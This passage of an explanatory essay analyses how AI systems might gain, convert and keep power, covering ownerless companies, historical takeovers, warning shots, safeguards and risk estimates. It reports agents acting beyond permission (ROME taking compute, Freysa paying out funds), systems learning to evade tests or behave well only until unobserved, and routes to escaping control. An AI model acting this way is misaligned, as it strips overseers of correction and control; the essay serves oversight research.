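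Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that courts interpret a statute in light of its purpose, and that legislators who made LLCs flexible to benefit their owners did not mean to create companies without owners. He seems more likely to be right about how a judge would rule if a memberless company had hurt someone and its assets were at stake. His argument is less reassuring if nobody sues, since a company can trade for years before a court looks at its rulebook.

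Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern but found the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki warned that criminals and terrorists would be the most likely users of such companies, because a program can't go to prison and the threat of losing everything may not deter it. LoPucki also expected states to be slow to ban these companies, because they earn fees from registrations and a founder rejected by one state could go to another.

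The scheme has practical weaknesses that don't depend on how a court reads the statute. The founder must give up her money permanently, which few people want to do. American banks must record the name of an individual who controls a company before opening an account for it, so the program would need a human front or would have to use only cryptocurrency. It would also have to pay for computers that somebody else could switch off. Such a company could probably own a website and some bitcoin for years without trouble, but owning a chip factory would involve lenders, inspectors and insurers, who would all want to know who they were dealing with.

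Together, though, the rules leave a gap. Britain allows a company to be a director as long as one other director is human. If British courts accepted a foreign company without members, software could control a director's vote, provided one human agreed to serve as a director too. Legislators could close the gap by requiring every director to be human, as Delaware does. The proposal in Delaware to allow companies run by an AI agent would instead give software more control, but at least openly and under supervision.

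### Control, advice and publicity

So far, AI systems have had real control only where the sums were small. Claudius set prices and Luna picked staff without asking anyone first, but people owned everything in their two shops and could stop either agent within minutes. Freysa gave away $47,000 that its developers had told it to keep. ROME took computing power without permission, but lost it once its developers understood the alert.

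Where large sums are at stake, AI only gives advice. Proxy IQ's recommendations concern far more money than all the AI-run shops and wallets together, but a portfolio manager can reject any recommendation. VITAL was a borderline case, because the directors had agreed to accept its refusals. Outsiders can't easily tell how close a firm is to letting AI make the decisions, since firms rarely publish how often they overrule their software.

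Most of the rest is publicity. Aiden's board seat carries no vote, SKAI's probably carries none that a court would enforce, and Truth Terminal's fortune belongs to others. The publicity does have some effect, because it gets people used to the idea of AI on boards. But the 41.3% result on the Remote Labor Index is a much better reason to expect AI to gain economic power than any of these examples.

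## Whether AI power would spread, and whether people could take it back

So far AI systems have gained only small amounts of power, usually one kind at a time. They would be much more dangerous if they could convert one kind of power into another, for instance by using stolen money to buy a politician's support, then using that support to get a law changed. The harm from this conversion would depend on how easily it worked and whether people noticed in time to reverse it.

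### How one kind of power becomes another

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the economy will stop serving people once it no longer depends on their work. They also describe how the economy, culture and the state influence one another. The table gives one of their examples for each direction of influence, and a way an AI might use the same link.

| Direction | Example | What an AI might do |
|---|---|---|
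| Economy to culture | Companies buy media outlets | Pay for popular shows that make data centres look good |
| Economy to state | Companies lobby and give to campaigns | Fund a friendly candidate through a company it controls |
| State to economy | Governments decide which contracts are enforceable | Help draft a law that lets AI systems own property |
| State to culture | Governments influence what schools teach | Advise a ministry on its new textbooks |
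| Culture to state | Public opinion affects who wins elections | Persuade voters to reject limits on AI |
| Culture to economy | A stigma stops an industry from attracting talented staff | Put graduates off working for companies that audit AI |

Technology isn't in this scheme, but it is also linked to economic and political power. A better chip design brings in money, which buys more chips. A government that relied on one AI for its air defences would have to listen to whoever controlled that AI.

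Kulveit and colleagues point out that these links can work against people, though people often expect the links to protect them because voters can restrain companies and customers can boycott them. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both government policy and attitudes to smoking.

Using one system to restrain another can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose many people disliked how AI-made entertainment had changed their country's culture and asked the government to regulate it. The government would then have more control over what people could say and hear. If voters tried to check the government by making more decisions themselves, whoever shaped their opinions would gain more influence over the law.

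But people often fail to turn one kind of power into another. Michael Bloomberg, one of the richest people in the world, spent about $1 billion on his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and won only American Samoa. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when police arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison and lost his oil company. And many powerful officials are neither rich nor famous.

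Attempts to convert one kind of power into another often fail because they usually need someone else's agreement. Voters have to choose the candidate, a bank has to open the account, and a court has to recognise the owner. An AI would find it harder than a billionaire does to get most of these agreements. It would have the least trouble where nobody checks the customer's identity, such as when a program pays for rented computers with cryptocurrency. Technological and economic power therefore seem the easiest kinds for an AI to convert into each other.

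The need for agreement also makes it easier to notice when one kind of power is being turned into another. A fortune might grow unnoticed for years, but its owner would have to deal with other people to buy influence with it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation, where this kind of exchange happens.

### The East India Company

At least one company has converted economic power into political power on an enormous scale. English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for a century and a half it was mainly a trading business with some forts and soldiers. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. Clive had secretly agreed to put one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, on the throne, and Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the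 fighting. Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot.

Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company had won that right with soldiers paid for by trade, and it spent the taxes on goods to export and on more soldiers. By the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian. The Company didn't need to be stronger than India at any step, because the Mughal empire was already breaking up and a local ruler or banker nearly always wanted its help.

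Britain's Parliament eventually took this power away. In 1772 the Company ran short of money and asked for a government loan, and the next year Parliament demanded some control over the Company. A government board began supervising it in 1784. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and in 1858, 101 years after Plassey, the Crown took over its territory following a huge rebellion.

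Parliament could do this because the Company depended on a charter, which from 1793 came up for renewal every twenty years. AI companies also depend on permits, courts and electricity, so governments have ways to control them. But the people of Bengal had no vote on the charter, and in 1858 the British Crown replaced the Company as their ruler. A government that took power back from an AI system could likewise keep that power for itself.

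### The conquistadors as a precedent

Much faster conquests have also happened. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

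Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world if its technology and diplomacy are better than its enemies', even if the advantage isn't overwhelming. It can succeed even while its members fight among themselves, as these conquerors did. He suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win, but by the end the advisers would be the real rulers.

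Historians object that the usual story leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. Kokotajlo's own figures give Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies at the final assault, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* that the Aztec empire could not have fallen without such allies, above all the Tlaxcaltecs, who saw a chance to overturn the existing order. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

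The other objection is that disease helped the Spaniards defeat the Aztecs. Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*, a textbook account, calls European viruses "even more powerful weapons" than the Spaniards' steel and gunpowder. According to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, smallpox contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew that limit after reading three long history books. He later said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

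Kokotajlo could argue that the Aztecs and Incas would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards even if disease had killed nine people in ten. But an epidemic also kills rulers and commanders, and survivors may fight over who replaces them, so an empire can lose a much larger share of its strength than of its population. Afonso is a better example for Kokotajlo because he had no help from disease. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, one of the most important.

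The three cases leave out the Spaniards' failures. They never subdued the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to take hostage, and they didn't conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. Societies with a single ruler seem to have been easier to seize than those where many people held power.

The conquest of Mexico is a better precedent for political power than for technological power because of the part allies played in it. Cortés's Tlaxcaltec allies thought they were using him against the Aztecs, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the Tlaxcaltecs. A politician who used a misaligned AI against a rival could make the same mistake. People have some advantages that the Tlaxcaltecs lacked. They can test an AI before relying on it, examine its internal workings, and switch off the computers it runs on.

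### Warning shots and correction

People could correct a power-seeking AI most easily if they caught it early. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Correcting the AI would be much harder if it had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. He expects some early, containable incidents, which he calls "warning shots", because weaker systems are worse at judging what they can get away with.

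A serious incident could also change how people treat AI in general. Companies might recall products, legislators might pass new laws, and governments might agree on limits. Carlsmith takes some comfort from past cases where people limited a technology. Accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950.

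Even if people see a problem, they may not be able to solve it. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Carlsmith recounts an example from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too fast. His program tested each mutant separately and deleted those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" until it was over. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, so some still passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards.

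Warning shots may also become rarer as AI systems become more capable, whether or not they become safer. A system that can predict which attempts will fail won't make them. People might then dismiss the earlier incidents as the mistakes of an unintelligent machine. The better test results of models newer than Mythos 5 could mislead people in the same way.

Even people who understand the danger may carry on. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, but emissions continue.

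Something similar may be happening inside AI companies. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

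Holding back a model's release would be a real correction, and a costly one for a company with competitors. But if the company kept using the model for its own research, it would still be giving the model technological power, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice if something went wrong.

Carlsmith describes other ways that correction could fail. AI might improve so fast that people have no time to learn from one incident before the next. Safer systems might cost more or do less, so that careful companies fall behind careless ones. And an AI that behaved well only to earn trust might start misbehaving once other AI systems have caused so much disorder that it no longer expects to get caught.

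If correction failed, people might have to share power with an AI they couldn't remove. Carlsmith imagines one with so many backup copies that people could get rid of it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might reach a compromise with the AI that confined it to part of the world or the economy. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last, because the AI would still exist and still have reasons to seek more power.

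### How quickly people could act

How long it would take to reverse an AI's gains depends on the kind of power. The table gives rough judgements for the main cases.

| What an AI might gain | How visible the growth is | Who could stop it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen computing power | Hard to see, though security alarms catch some of it | The computers' owner | Minutes, unless copies have spread |
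| Control of factories and robots | The buildings are obvious, but their real purpose may not be | Owners, inspectors, electricity suppliers | Hours to cut the power, but years to replace a factory people need |
| Influence over the public | People can see the posts, but not who runs the accounts | Online platforms, journalists, rival campaigns | Days to close accounts, but opinions may last |
| Influence over officials | Hard to see, since advice is usually private | The officials, or anyone who checks the advice | A day to change advisers, but perhaps years to repeal a law |
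| Money and property | Banks can see accounts, but cryptocurrency is harder to trace to an owner | Banks, courts, tax authorities | Hours to freeze an account, but years to win a lawsuit |
| Control of a firm through advice | Hard to see, since minutes record only the decision | Directors and shareholders | One meeting, if the firm can still run without the AI |

In most of these cases somebody could act within days. Noticing the problem, proving it and accepting the downsides of fixing it take longer. The US government sued Google in October 2020 for illegally monopolising internet search. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and ordered remedies only in September 2025. Over the same five years, OpenAI's leading model went from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

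Governments can move much faster when they don't have to prove a case in court. In 2026, US export controls interrupted use of Claude Fable 5 partway through a test of how well it did freelance work. The controls worked because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A government couldn't do the same to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Dependence on AI systems makes every kind of power they gain harder to take back. A grocery wholesaler could switch off its AI ordering system in the first month and lose very little. After ten years, with no buyers left on its staff or at any competitor, switching the system off might leave shops empty. The directors might have to keep it running even if they saw clearly how much control they had handed over.

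### Matching safeguards to the kind of power

No single measure deals with all three kinds of power, because different people are in a position to notice and stop each one.

To take back technological power, people outside the AI companies need to know what the strongest systems can do and what they have been doing. The White House says that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments from September 2026.

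Outside auditors could be very useful, particularly if they can examine unreleased models and the records of what AI agents did with a company's computers. But the companies are due to hire them a month before the standards are due, so at first the auditors may have no common rules to apply. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may also choose a lenient one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, until Enron collapsed in 2001. An auditor would be harder to pressure if it also reported to a government.

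Limits on computing could restrict how many copies of itself an AI runs, since each copy needs chips. Companies that rent out computers could check who their large customers are, and cap how much computing any AI agent can rent without a person's approval. But a fixed limit would weaken as software improved. Suppose a dangerous ability now needs 100 times more computing than the limit allows. If the amount it needs fell 13-fold a year, as fast as the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen recently, the ability would fit within the limit in less than two years.

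When AI is used to gain political power, its use should be disclosed. Labels on AI-written messages don't seem to make them less persuasive, so they are mainly useful for helping journalists and regulators find out who is behind a campaign. Lobbying rules could require firms to report how they use AI and to show that people agreed to the use of their names. Agencies could then contact a random sample of the supposed senders. Even if only 3% of the names on thousands of letters were false, 100 replies would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false name. But replies can be hard to get, and the Los Angeles air pollution authority received only five.

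Disclosure helps less with private advice, because an official may not realise that an assistant is slanting what it tells her. Governments could keep records of the advice and have a different company's system review a sample. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how complex laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They would also develop AI "delegates" to represent people's interests in decisions that move too fast for people to follow.

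The simplest rule for limiting AI's economic power is to require companies to have human directors, as several countries already do, and human owners, so that an AI can't build up property it could lawfully defend in court. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI ownership of assets, raising taxes on income from AI, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. To check whether people still make the decisions, they would track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised.

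Kulveit and colleagues expect rules like these to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't. A board of humans who accept every AI recommendation would also satisfy the rule. The East India Company's charter suggests a useful addition, which is to make an AI's authority over a firm's spending expire every year. The directors would then have to renew it deliberately, and they could first require proof that the staff can still manage without it.

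### What people would lose

If these safeguards failed, people could lose power in several different senses. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three.

Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over how the players train and who plays where, but this isn't domination, because the players have agreed to it and benefit from it. An AI that, for its own purposes, ran a country's police and decided who could travel would dominate the people who lived there.

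Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent daily lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter or keep up friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation, which could happen even if people are comfortable. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

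An AI could gain power without causing any of these losses. In an example from Bales, a researcher who cures a cancer may get rich, but the patients gain too. The danger comes from how an AI gets and uses its power. For example, it might take land that people need, or control people so that they can't switch it off.

To dominate people by force, an AI would have to be strong enough to control them but still have something to gain from their work or something to fear from their resistance. Bales calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists. Even an AI in that range might prefer to trade, because force is risky and people would have AI systems of their own to help them fight back.

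An AI outside that range could still incapacitate people by taking the resources they live on. But it would need goals that no amount of resources could satisfy, and the strength to take nearly everything. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on AI being extremely powerful, and that the arguments for expecting such power are speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

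This is somewhat reassuring about a single AI with limitless ambitions, but less so about large numbers of AI systems with modest aims. Bales mentions that many systems, each taking a little, could together strip people of what they need, but he leaves that case for others to analyse. Gradual disempowerment is a version of it, and it wouldn't require any AI strong enough to defeat people.

Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious, and he doesn't claim that people have a deep right to rule over them forever. He objects to AI systems forcing people to share power before they understand what they are choosing.

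### How likely a catastrophe is

Carlsmith reached his 2021 estimate of about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six claims about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Probability | Chance that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI agents that understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
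| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that won't seek power are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

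In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Treating the first two claims as certain and keeping his other numbers gives 9.9%. The past few years may justify that certainty, since companies are spending enormous sums on AI agents and the agents already surpass most experts at some important tasks.

Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for each claim. Splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look too unlikely, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. On the other hand, he acknowledges that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

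Other estimates measure different things. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months debating the risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Andrew Critch, a researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gave a much higher figure for a gradual loss of control.

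| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% (median) | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | AI causes human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years |
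| AI researchers, 2023 | 10% (median) | The same outcome, because people can't control AI, with no time limit |
| Critch, 2024 | 50% | People gradually give up control to AI after it reaches human level, and die out as a result |

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. People could lose power permanently without dying out, so an estimate for extinction alone should be lower than one that covers both outcomes. But Critch's figure and the superforecasters' figure both concern extinction, and Critch's is more than 100 times as high. A gap that large reflects real disagreement about how AI will develop and how people will respond.

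All these estimates also predate the advances of 2026. The superforecasters especially underestimated how fast AI would progress. They gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025, while the AI experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters could still be right about extinction, since an AI can be very good at mathematics without seeking power, but they made that forecast while underestimating how capable AI would soon be.
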